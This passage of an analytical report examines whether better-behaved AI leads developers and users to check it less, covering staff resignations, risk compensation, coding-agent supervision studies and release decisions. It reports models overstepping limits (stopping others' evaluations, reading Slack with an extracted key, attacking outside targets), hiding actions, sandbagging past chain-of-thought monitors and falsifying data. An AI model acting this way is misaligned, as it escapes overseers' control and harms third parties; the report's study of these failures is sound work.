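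Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning, not the staff's, so they can't establish whether developers have become more confident. OpenAI asked them to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. Their assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public information from what they published.

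The Decoder reports that METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents, to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would deal with the cause. To test the critique, investigators would also have to ask the staff who let the run continue on 27 June how dangerous they thought it was, and why.

Haste is at least as plausible an explanation. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory. By then it had removed the shared credential from new work, blocked known weak points and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw, so staff may reasonably have thought they had fixed the problem. But the agents soon found another flaw. Some of them had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open, so the delay in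 closing these may have affected what the model learned. A longer pause would have given OpenAI more time to find out what the agents had been doing.

Cost may also have played a part. Giving each agent its own copy of Artifactory would have prevented this message board, but it would presumably have been more expensive and slower to set up. A company can choose to save money and time in this way without having any opinion about whether its models are aligned.

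### Robinson's account of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In October 2026 he explained his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* called *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

Robinson thinks OpenAI is too confident. In passages quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he writes that the situation calls for humility, which doesn't come naturally to people who "have succeeded through their extreme confidence". He says their approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

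This is strong testimony for the critique's claim about belief, because Robinson worked on safety and saw many launches from inside. But the success he refers to is that of iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an interview with the broadcaster Scott Simon, Robinson says this approach worked well for chatbots. He says agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy than OpenAI's systems needed even a few months earlier.

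People tend to trust a method they have seen work many times, whether or not their safety training also improved performance. RLHF helped make chatbots useful, so the alignment bonus may have contributed indirectly to OpenAI's confidence. Robinson's complaint is about pace and culture, however, so this link is an inference.

Robinson also doesn't accuse the industry of neglecting alignment research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him from *The Ezra Klein Show*, where he called alignment a scientific problem, not an engineering one. He said the trouble is that "we don't know how", not a shortage of resources or effort. He did find a shortage of expertise from other industries. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he met at OpenAI had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to build in enough redundancy that one person's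 mistake can't cause a disaster.

In response, OpenAI said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. A spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but pauses after an incident are weak evidence of how careful it was before.

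Some of Robinson's former colleagues were more direct. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepted the core of the criticism, saying that practices that worked a year ago are not enough to prevent serious incidents with current models. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a "massive success" and argued that if much larger models are now too dangerous to build, the company will have learned this by deploying the earlier ones.

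Roon was replying to Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to spread the idea. Brundage still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way. He objects to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about when doing so speeds up shipping but not learning. Such a company does not wrongly believe that its product is safe.

Mowshowitz reports overconfidence at Anthropic as well. He rates its safety culture above OpenAI's, but recent conversations gave him the impression that many of its staff expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their competitors. This is one critic's summary of private conversations. If it is accurate, these employees are confident because they trust their own competence, which again is different from taking a model's performance as a sign of safety.

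### Christiano and the other warnings

Paul Christiano co-invented RLHF, but his remarks in the Hinton Lectures, a public series on the dangers of advanced AI, don't suggest that the alignment bonus has made him confident. He said there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from humanity within three years. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he hopes the actual chance is much lower because they won't build it that way. He also said that any such number is somebody's subjective opinion.

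Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published lectures, summarises this view more bluntly, saying that nobody can yet count on any of the fixes to work.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. So at least one person with formal responsibility for safety there is not reassured. He gave the lectures in a personal capacity. His main job is at the Alignment Research Center, where he is working on a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

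Christiano's coin flip can't be directly compared with Dalrymple's 5–8%, because Dalrymple was estimating the chance of extinction, while Christiano was talking about a loss of control that many people might survive, assuming developers take the fastest route. Their reasons are easier to compare. Dalrymple was reassured by how well aligned models were at the start of 2026. Christiano found the months before his lectures extremely alarming, and part of his argument is that AI will soon be much more capable.

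Robinson also treats greater capability as a reason for more care, so both men's reactions to better performance are the opposite of what the critique predicts. They are not a representative sample, since people who feel reassured have less reason to resign in public or give lectures about AI takeover.

Other departures are even harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). But he gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

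In *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, Shapira interviewed Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its contract with the US military. ("P(doom)" is slang for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Turner thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, so his resignation does not show a lack of confidence in it. Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he was optimistic. The number of people leaving safety work is therefore very weak evidence about whether those who remain have become complacent.

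### Commercial pressure

Several of the people who left do point to the pressure to sell as a cause. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2025). Hitzig feared that the advertising business OpenAI was building would lead it to abandon its promises to users. Robinson describes a company that rushes from one launch to the next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace made this nearly impossible.

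These accounts come from people with grievances, and they cover different decisions over more than two years. They still fit the Hugging Face timeline better than the critique does. People under pressure to finish a test or launch a product may fail to act on a warning even if they think the risk is serious and don't believe that safety is nearly solved.

The alignment bonus could add to this pressure without changing anyone's opinion about safety. Suppose an assistant would earn $10 million a week without alignment training and $15 million with it. A four-week delay for further testing would then cost $60 million in lost sales instead of $40 million. A manager who thinks the danger is the same in both cases has a stronger reason to skip the delay when the assistant earns more. The bonus could therefore explain some of the haste that Robinson describes, even if nobody at OpenAI took better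 performance as a sign of safety.

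## Whether people check a well-behaved system less

How closely people check an AI system is easier to measure than what they believe about its safety. The evidence comes from programmers who supervise AI agents, recruiters who take advice from an algorithm, and an old argument about seat belts. Some of it shows people checking less as a system gets better, but this supports the critique only if they check less than the remaining risk warrants.

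### Risk compensation and automation complacency

Risk compensation is usually a choice. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, giving up some of the extra safety to get home sooner, and may be judging the danger correctly.

Automation complacency is a lapse of attention in which a person whose job is to watch an automatic system stops watching closely because the system almost always works. The person may gain nothing from this and may not notice it happening. Someone who has seen a machine work 500 times in a row might still say, if asked, that it's dangerous to look away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar lapse, called "approval fatigue", in which programmers click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

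The two problems need different remedies. Better information can help a driver who has misjudged the danger, but it may do little for a bored supervisor who already understands it. Changing the supervisor's task may work better, for example by asking for fewer decisions or giving the routine ones to a machine. Both problems can occur at once. A company might give an agent more work because it seems reliable, while the employee supposed to watch that work stops paying attention.

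Automation complacency fits poorly with the critique's claim that people check less because they believe safety is closer to solved. A supervisor may check less out of boredom, without holding that belief.

### How extra use can cancel a safety gain

A simple model shows how a safer system can cause more failures:

expected failures = failure rate per action × number of unchecked actions.

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its actions, and its users leave 1,000 actions a month unchecked. They can expect 20 uncaught failures a month. A new version fails on only 0.5% of actions, so the users let it take 10,000 a month unchecked. They can now expect 50 uncaught failures, because the failure rate fell by a factor of four while unchecked use grew by a factor of ten. At 4,000 unchecked actions, the expected number would have stayed at 20. Uncaught failures increase whenever unchecked use grows by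 a larger factor than the failure rate falls.

The users may still have made a good decision, since 10,000 actions presumably get more done than 1,000. Suppose checking an action takes $1 of someone's time and catches any failure, and an uncaught failure costs $100. When the agent fails 2% of the time, a check prevents $2 of expected damage and is worth doing. At 0.5% it prevents only 50 cents, and a sensible user stops checking. But if a failure costs $1,000, a check at that rate prevents $5 of expected damage, so checking is still worthwhile. People are more likely to stop too early when somebody else pays for the failures.

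The model also assumes that an action is either checked or not. If a reviewer catches only one failure in ten, nine-tenths of the actions are in effect unchecked, even if the reviewer approved every one.

### What happened after car safety rules

The best-known dispute about risk compensation concerns American cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government required several safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices.

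The economist Sam Peltzman thought that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of car safety rules. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he found evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" since the rules began. In an article from the same year, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, his most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". His figures suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. One would expect this pattern if drivers felt better protected and drove less carefully.

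Drivers could have cancelled out the devices' entire benefit without changing their driving dramatically. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, drivers would have had to become only 20% more dangerous to do so.

Other researchers disagreed about whether this happened. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with several studies in which seat belts and the required designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but said the devices' direct effects "appear to swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data, found little or no offset, and concluded that the rules had been important in reducing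 deaths.

The later estimates suggest that a complete offset is unlikely but a partial one is possible. The size of the offset is hard to measure. National death totals don't show how any individual drove, and they change for many reasons besides safety rules. Police records leave out most drivers who didn't crash. Drivers in simulators face no danger, so they have much less reason to drive differently.

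This research can show that risk compensation is possible and that it needn't cancel a safety gain, but it can't establish the size of the effect at AI companies. Drivers share the danger they create, whereas most of the harm from a careless AI release could fall on people outside the company, much as Peltzman thought drivers' confidence harmed pedestrians. Exposure can also grow much faster, because a company can run ten times as many copies of an agent as soon as it has the computing power, while a seat belt doesn't lead anyone to drive ten times as far. Unlike most drivers, however, AI companies employ people to measure failures.

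Alignment training also differs from a padded instrument panel in that it can make the product more useful, so people may use a model more even if they don't feel any safer. A rise in use after alignment training is therefore weaker evidence of risk compensation than faster driving after a seat-belt law.

### Recruiters with better and worse advice

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* directly tested whether people make less effort when an AI is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each candidate was at mathematics. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

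He randomly assigned the recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI tools, and told them roughly how accurate their tool was. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback on each decision. The results below come from the other 32, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Help received | Followed the advice | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
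| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| AI that was always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but they didn't clearly click on more information. The evidence is weaker for the paper's headline claim that better advice led to worse decisions. If the two tools had equal effects, chance would produce a gap in correct decisions this large about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored each decision on a ten-point scale that took the recruiter's confidence into account. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored higher on that scale, and chance would produce a gap that large about 5 or 6% of the time.

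Dell'Acqua models why better advice might produce more errors. A recruiter can accept the AI's recommendation or check it by working out the answer. Suppose a correct decision is worth $10 to the recruiter and the effort of checking costs $1. The recruiter then checks whenever the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the chance is 15%, the recruiter checks and gets every decision right. If a better AI lowers it to 8%, the recruiter stops checking and gets 8% of decisions wrong. The recruiter still comes out ahead, averaging $9.20 per decision instead of $9, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off.

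Dell'Acqua says that, for simplicity, his model assumes effort always leads to the right answer. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time when working alone, so an AI that was right 85% of the time was better at the task than they were.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same results. He argues that the recruiters with the 85% AI lost accuracy by overruling it too often, since accepting all of its advice would have made them right 85% of the time instead of 74%. He also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the instructions differed in more than the percentage. For example, they described one tool as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well". He is more hopeful that the findings on time and effort would replicate.

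The experiment shows that people spent less time when the AI was better, but not that they checked too little. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those working alone, while the weaker AI led recruiters to work harder and spend longer. Even when told that a tool was right more than 99% of the time, recruiters rejected about 15% of its advice.

The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a researcher, revisited the experiment in 2026 because it is relevant to people who oversee AI agents. The recruiters made many decisions of similar importance, so an average fairly measured their performance. But someone overseeing an agent may see hundreds of harmless actions and one that would destroy a company's data.

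### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. When Anthropic began studying how people supervise it, it required the user's approval before each such action unless the user changed the settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

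Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. This is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, getting stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of the extra interruptions may have improved the work without making it any safer.

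Anthropic's staff also stepped in less as the agent improved. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have had fewer mistakes to correct. The study didn't count the mistakes they missed, so it can't show whether they had become too trusting.

Better models may not be the main reason people give agents more freedom. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If users were responding only to better models, turn length should have jumped with each release, but it rose smoothly. Anthropic thinks growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may all have contributed.

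More people are using agents, too. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. If the number of sessions doubles and the share without approval also doubles, the number of unapproved sessions quadruples. The failure rate would then have to fall by three-quarters to keep the number of failures the same.

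Most of these failures would probably be minor. In a separate sample of actions by agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard. But people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as a task gets longer. Claude made all of these classifications, and Anthropic could not always see what safeguards its customers had.

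*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) gives much better evidence that people check too little. It describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent in an environment set up for the study. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring.

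Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous command before it runs, not whether they can find faults in finished code.

Approving permission requests without reading them is hard to defend as a sensible way to save effort, because it takes time and gives almost no protection. A programmer who switched the requests off would at least save that time. Approving them unread looks more like automation complacency than risk compensation.

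The experiment doesn't show that good behaviour caused the lapse. Every tester used the same kind of agent, so nobody compared a reliable one with an unreliable one. Tiredness and repetition could explain why people became less careful during a session. More than four in five testers missed the dangerous command even early on, before many requests had passed without trouble. They might have been more careful with their own code, where a mistake could have had consequences for them.

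Ordinary use suggests a similar problem. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but this figure means little alone because most commands are safe. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They may find plans easier to judge than single commands, or they may disagree with plans more often.

Anthropic used the experiment to argue for auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. People caught only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have raised the figure to just 89.6%. About 11% of dangerous commands get through with the classifier alone, compared with 86% with user approval alone. If those rates held in ordinary use, the agent could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the benefit disappeared. Anthropic reports that auto mode users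 on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes than other users. This is only a rough measure of how much more the agent does, but the increase is far less than eightfold, so auto mode users are probably safer even though they check less.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and some of its other evidence is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier at first missed 12% of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

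### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described a similar change in how it supervised Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected customers. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reproduces the central passage from the model's system card, which calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model Anthropic had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". The passage also says the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic had released.

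Anthropic explains this by comparison with mountain guides. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and can follow them to more remote places. In an invented example, a novice has one accident in every 1,000 easy climbs and an expert has one in every 4,000. If clients hired the expert for routes ten times as dangerous, the expert would have one accident in every 400 climbs.

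The guide argument is about ability and exposure, and doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the guide. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* summarises it, more capable models can do more harm if they fail. This is separate from the rock climber argument, in which safety measures make the eventual failure worse.

The comparison to a guide leaves out part of the danger. A guide's accidents are mostly honest mistakes, but Anthropic's risk update excludes those and covers actions that break the company's written principles for Claude or are plainly undesirable, such as tampering with safety research. Mythos Preview's skill at software engineering and cybersecurity also made it better at getting around restrictions, so the model could weaken the precautions as well as take on harder work.

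Anthropic's staff had seen "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in the model and "accordingly" used it quite broadly, often with more access and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. This is unusually direct evidence for the critique's claim about checking, because a developer says that good behaviour led it to supervise a model less.

It is weaker evidence that anyone mistook performance for safety. Anthropic names reliability and alignment together, and its staff would have had reason to use such a capable model even if it had behaved no better than the last one. The company also considered the consequences. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to reduce risks faster to keep them low. If that estimate was right, Anthropic knowingly accepted a small extra risk in return for more useful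 work. This is risk compensation, which a reader can object to without thinking anyone was deceived.

Anthropic says its other checks, including monitoring and alignment tests, were better than they had been for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. In its audits, for instance, the model under test could now use real software tools on isolated computers, which probably made some tests more realistic. The company was moderately confident that its automated monitoring would detect most of the harmful actions it was worried about. As with auto mode, machines took over some of the checking that people had done. But the later Mythos 5 incident showed that this kind of monitoring had limits.

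The model's remaining failures were rare but could be serious. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation that was no longer useful. The model stopped all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. In rare cases, early versions also seemed to hide what they had done.

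All the severe incidents of this kind involved versions from before some of Anthropic's most effective training. But staff were already using those versions extensively, and some outside customers had them too.

Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. One technical error let the reward depend on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Anthropic tries to prevent this because it could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of reasoning that monitors might check. The company didn't think its errors created a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

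Anthropic's confidence has since fallen somewhat. The first version of the update, dated 7 April, said Anthropic had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later the company narrowed this to a path to significant improvement on the kinds of failure it had already found in Mythos Preview. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The new rating applies to later models, so it doesn't prove the April estimate wrong. But Anthropic had judged it safe to supervise Mythos Preview less closely partly because of alignment tests and monitoring, and it is now less confident about what such evidence can rule out.

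## How alignment results enter decisions to release a model

Anthropic relied on alignment tests when it decided how much freedom to give Mythos Preview inside the company. Developers use the same kind of evidence to decide whether to release a model to customers. These decisions are useful for studying the complacency the critique describes, because companies often publish their reasons and sometimes admit later that those reasons were bad.

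### Why alignment training makes release more likely

A base model that answers a question with more questions is hard to sell. Bai and colleagues expected aligned models to be "more user-friendly and deployable than their raw counterparts". User-friendliness attracts customers, but a company's decision to deploy a model also depends on what could go wrong in public. A chatbot that insults people or helps plan a bank robbery can do its maker a lot of damage, so training that removes those answers also removes one reason to delay the release. It also gives the company something to publish, such as refusal rates and audit results, which staff who favour a release can cite.

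Developers are right to treat better behavior as a reason to release a model. This becomes a problem if training makes the model fit to sell without making it safe.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers an objection to his own worries, which is to ask why anyone would deploy an AI system that will end up seeking power its makers never meant it to have. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see them dying in crashes all the time. Similarly, a cleaning robot that killed its owners' cats would be hard to sell.

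Carlsmith worries less about badly behaved systems, which aren't useful, than about systems that behave well when it is useful for them to do so, and well enough to be "at least superficially attractive" to deploy. He thinks these may be substantially easier to build than systems that would never seek power in unintended ways. He also noticed that poor alignment was already limiting sales. GPT-3, a base model, seemed to know a lot of basic medicine, but users had difficulty getting that knowledge out of it.

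He says the decision to deploy depends on what people believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs may be wrong because they tested too little, because the tests didn't resemble real use, or because the system deceived them. They may also suspect a problem and deploy anyway, for profit or prestige, expecting to contain the harm. An alignment bonus could affect both beliefs and incentives, since the same training improves the test results and makes the product more valuable.

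Carlsmith's argument shows how alignment training could increase the number of dangerous models on the market, though it doesn't imply that companies should skip such training. Suppose developers build 100 models. Twenty are sound, 30 have serious hidden faults, and 50 misbehave so openly that nobody releases them. Developers therefore release 50 models, 30 of them faulty. Now suppose alignment training fixes half of the openly bad models and only makes the other half behave well enough to release. Developers release all 100, and 55 are faulty. A released model is slightly less likely to be faulty than before (55% instead of 60%), but nearly twice as many faulty models are in use.

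The numbers are made up, and nobody knows how often training aligns a model rather than just making it look aligned. The five decisions below show how OpenAI and Anthropic used the evidence they had.

| Date | Model | Performance | Safety results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Trial users liked it | Tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy | Released, then withdrawn within days |
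| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Stronger than the Claude models on general sale | Anthropic's best alignment results so far | Selected customers only |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's most capable model so far | Slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment | General release with extra filters |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | The most capable model OpenAI had broadly released | Better behaved than its predecessor, but harder to monitor | General release with limits on hacking |
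| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Planned release shelved |

### The GPT-4o update

The first case comes closest to what the critique describes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

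OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good before the launch. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and the launch process included no test for it.

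OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and a few people's unease, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025, and by Sunday the problem was clear. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

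OpenAI says launching the update was "the wrong call". Training on human feedback had made the model more pleasing, and the company gave that more weight than its testers' doubts. User approval was misleading evidence here, because people often like being flattered. Suppose that 60% of sound updates win an A/B test and 80% of sycophantic ones do. A developer who thinks an update is equally likely to be sound or sycophantic should lower the chance that it is sound to 43% if it wins.

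The case doesn't fully confirm the critique. OpenAI doesn't say anyone took the users' approval as proof of safety. Its safety tests at the time were mostly about malicious users, and it used tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. Staff probably thought they were settling a disagreement about the product's personality, which would mean they never asked whether that personality was safe.

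OpenAI also found GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, because millions of people were talking to the model. A rarer fault could have gone unnoticed for much longer. The company has since promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, on testers' judgement if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps this promise, it can't repeat the GPT-4o decision in the same way.

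### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

A year later Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model yet, from general release. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to everyone, although the model's *System Card* (2026) says its behaviour in tests was "slightly behind Mythos Preview" and roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8. Alignment results were therefore not the deciding factor in which of the two models Anthropic released widely.

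Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small number of trusted partners, but it adds classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. When the classifiers detect such a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says these new safeguards make Fable 5 safe for general release.

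Stronger performance counted against release in both decisions, at least for dangerous skills. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with biology because it was no longer clear that the model fell below the company's threshold for the ability to develop new biological weapons. Greater ability led to more caution here, the reverse of what the critique predicts. But policies like Anthropic's list particular dangers, so a model that gets better at drafting contracts triggers no new safeguard, even though many more offices will use it.

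The filters mainly defend against customers with bad intentions and do much less to stop a model from misbehaving by itself. Anthropic released Mythos 5 knowing that it sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. It reported that the model's internal activity suggests it is aware of crossing a line when it does this. General release also made it possible for a misaligned model to do serious harm by undermining research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. Anthropic still judged the overall alignment risk acceptable, calling it "low" in the card's summary and "very low" in a later chapter.

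Anthropic was also in a hurry. It says it concentrated on making the classifiers robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and left their precision for later. The filters would therefore block some harmless requests until Anthropic improved them. Launching sooner made the model less useful, whereas a developer made complacent by good results would be more likely to launch with filters that let too much through.

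### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra began similarly. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

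Two days later OpenAI released Astra, but limited its most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. The company also warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Alignment results played a much larger part in OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra than in Anthropic's release. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and says customers can delegate tasks with more confidence in its judgement. One of the main results on the page comes from a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting route into the surrounding infrastructure. Astra never tried to use that route, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did in 48%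 of runs (56% in the post from 1 September).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor raised 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, apparently without permission.

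The system card's unfavourable findings are about monitoring. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Astra writes less incriminating material there than earlier models did, has more control over what it writes, and can do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

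OpenAI weighed Astra's better behaviour against the poorer monitoring and chose to release the model. It wrote that Astra's greater respect for restrictions in tests "make[s] us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". This is the plainest statement in these five cases that alignment results were the grounds for a release.

But poor monitoring also makes the tests less trustworthy. If people can't tell from a model's reasoning why it behaved well, it is harder to know whether it had good motives or correctly guessed what the test was for. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

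Apollo Research, which tested the model for three days before release, found such awareness in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one experiment, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

When OpenAI looked only at coding tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement. But the comparison excludes only awareness that a model writes down, and Astra can do more without writing anything down.

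The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a less favorable result from a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. Its methods included offering malicious code to open-source projects and inventing identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. It often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected what it did.

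On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a comparison with Sol, the model Astra replaced. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that a pre-release Astra without OpenAI's hacking filters completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%. The model that OpenAI called its most aligned therefore did worse on this test than its predecessor. Some of the gap may come from skill, because the count leaves out attacks that Sol attempted but failed to complete.

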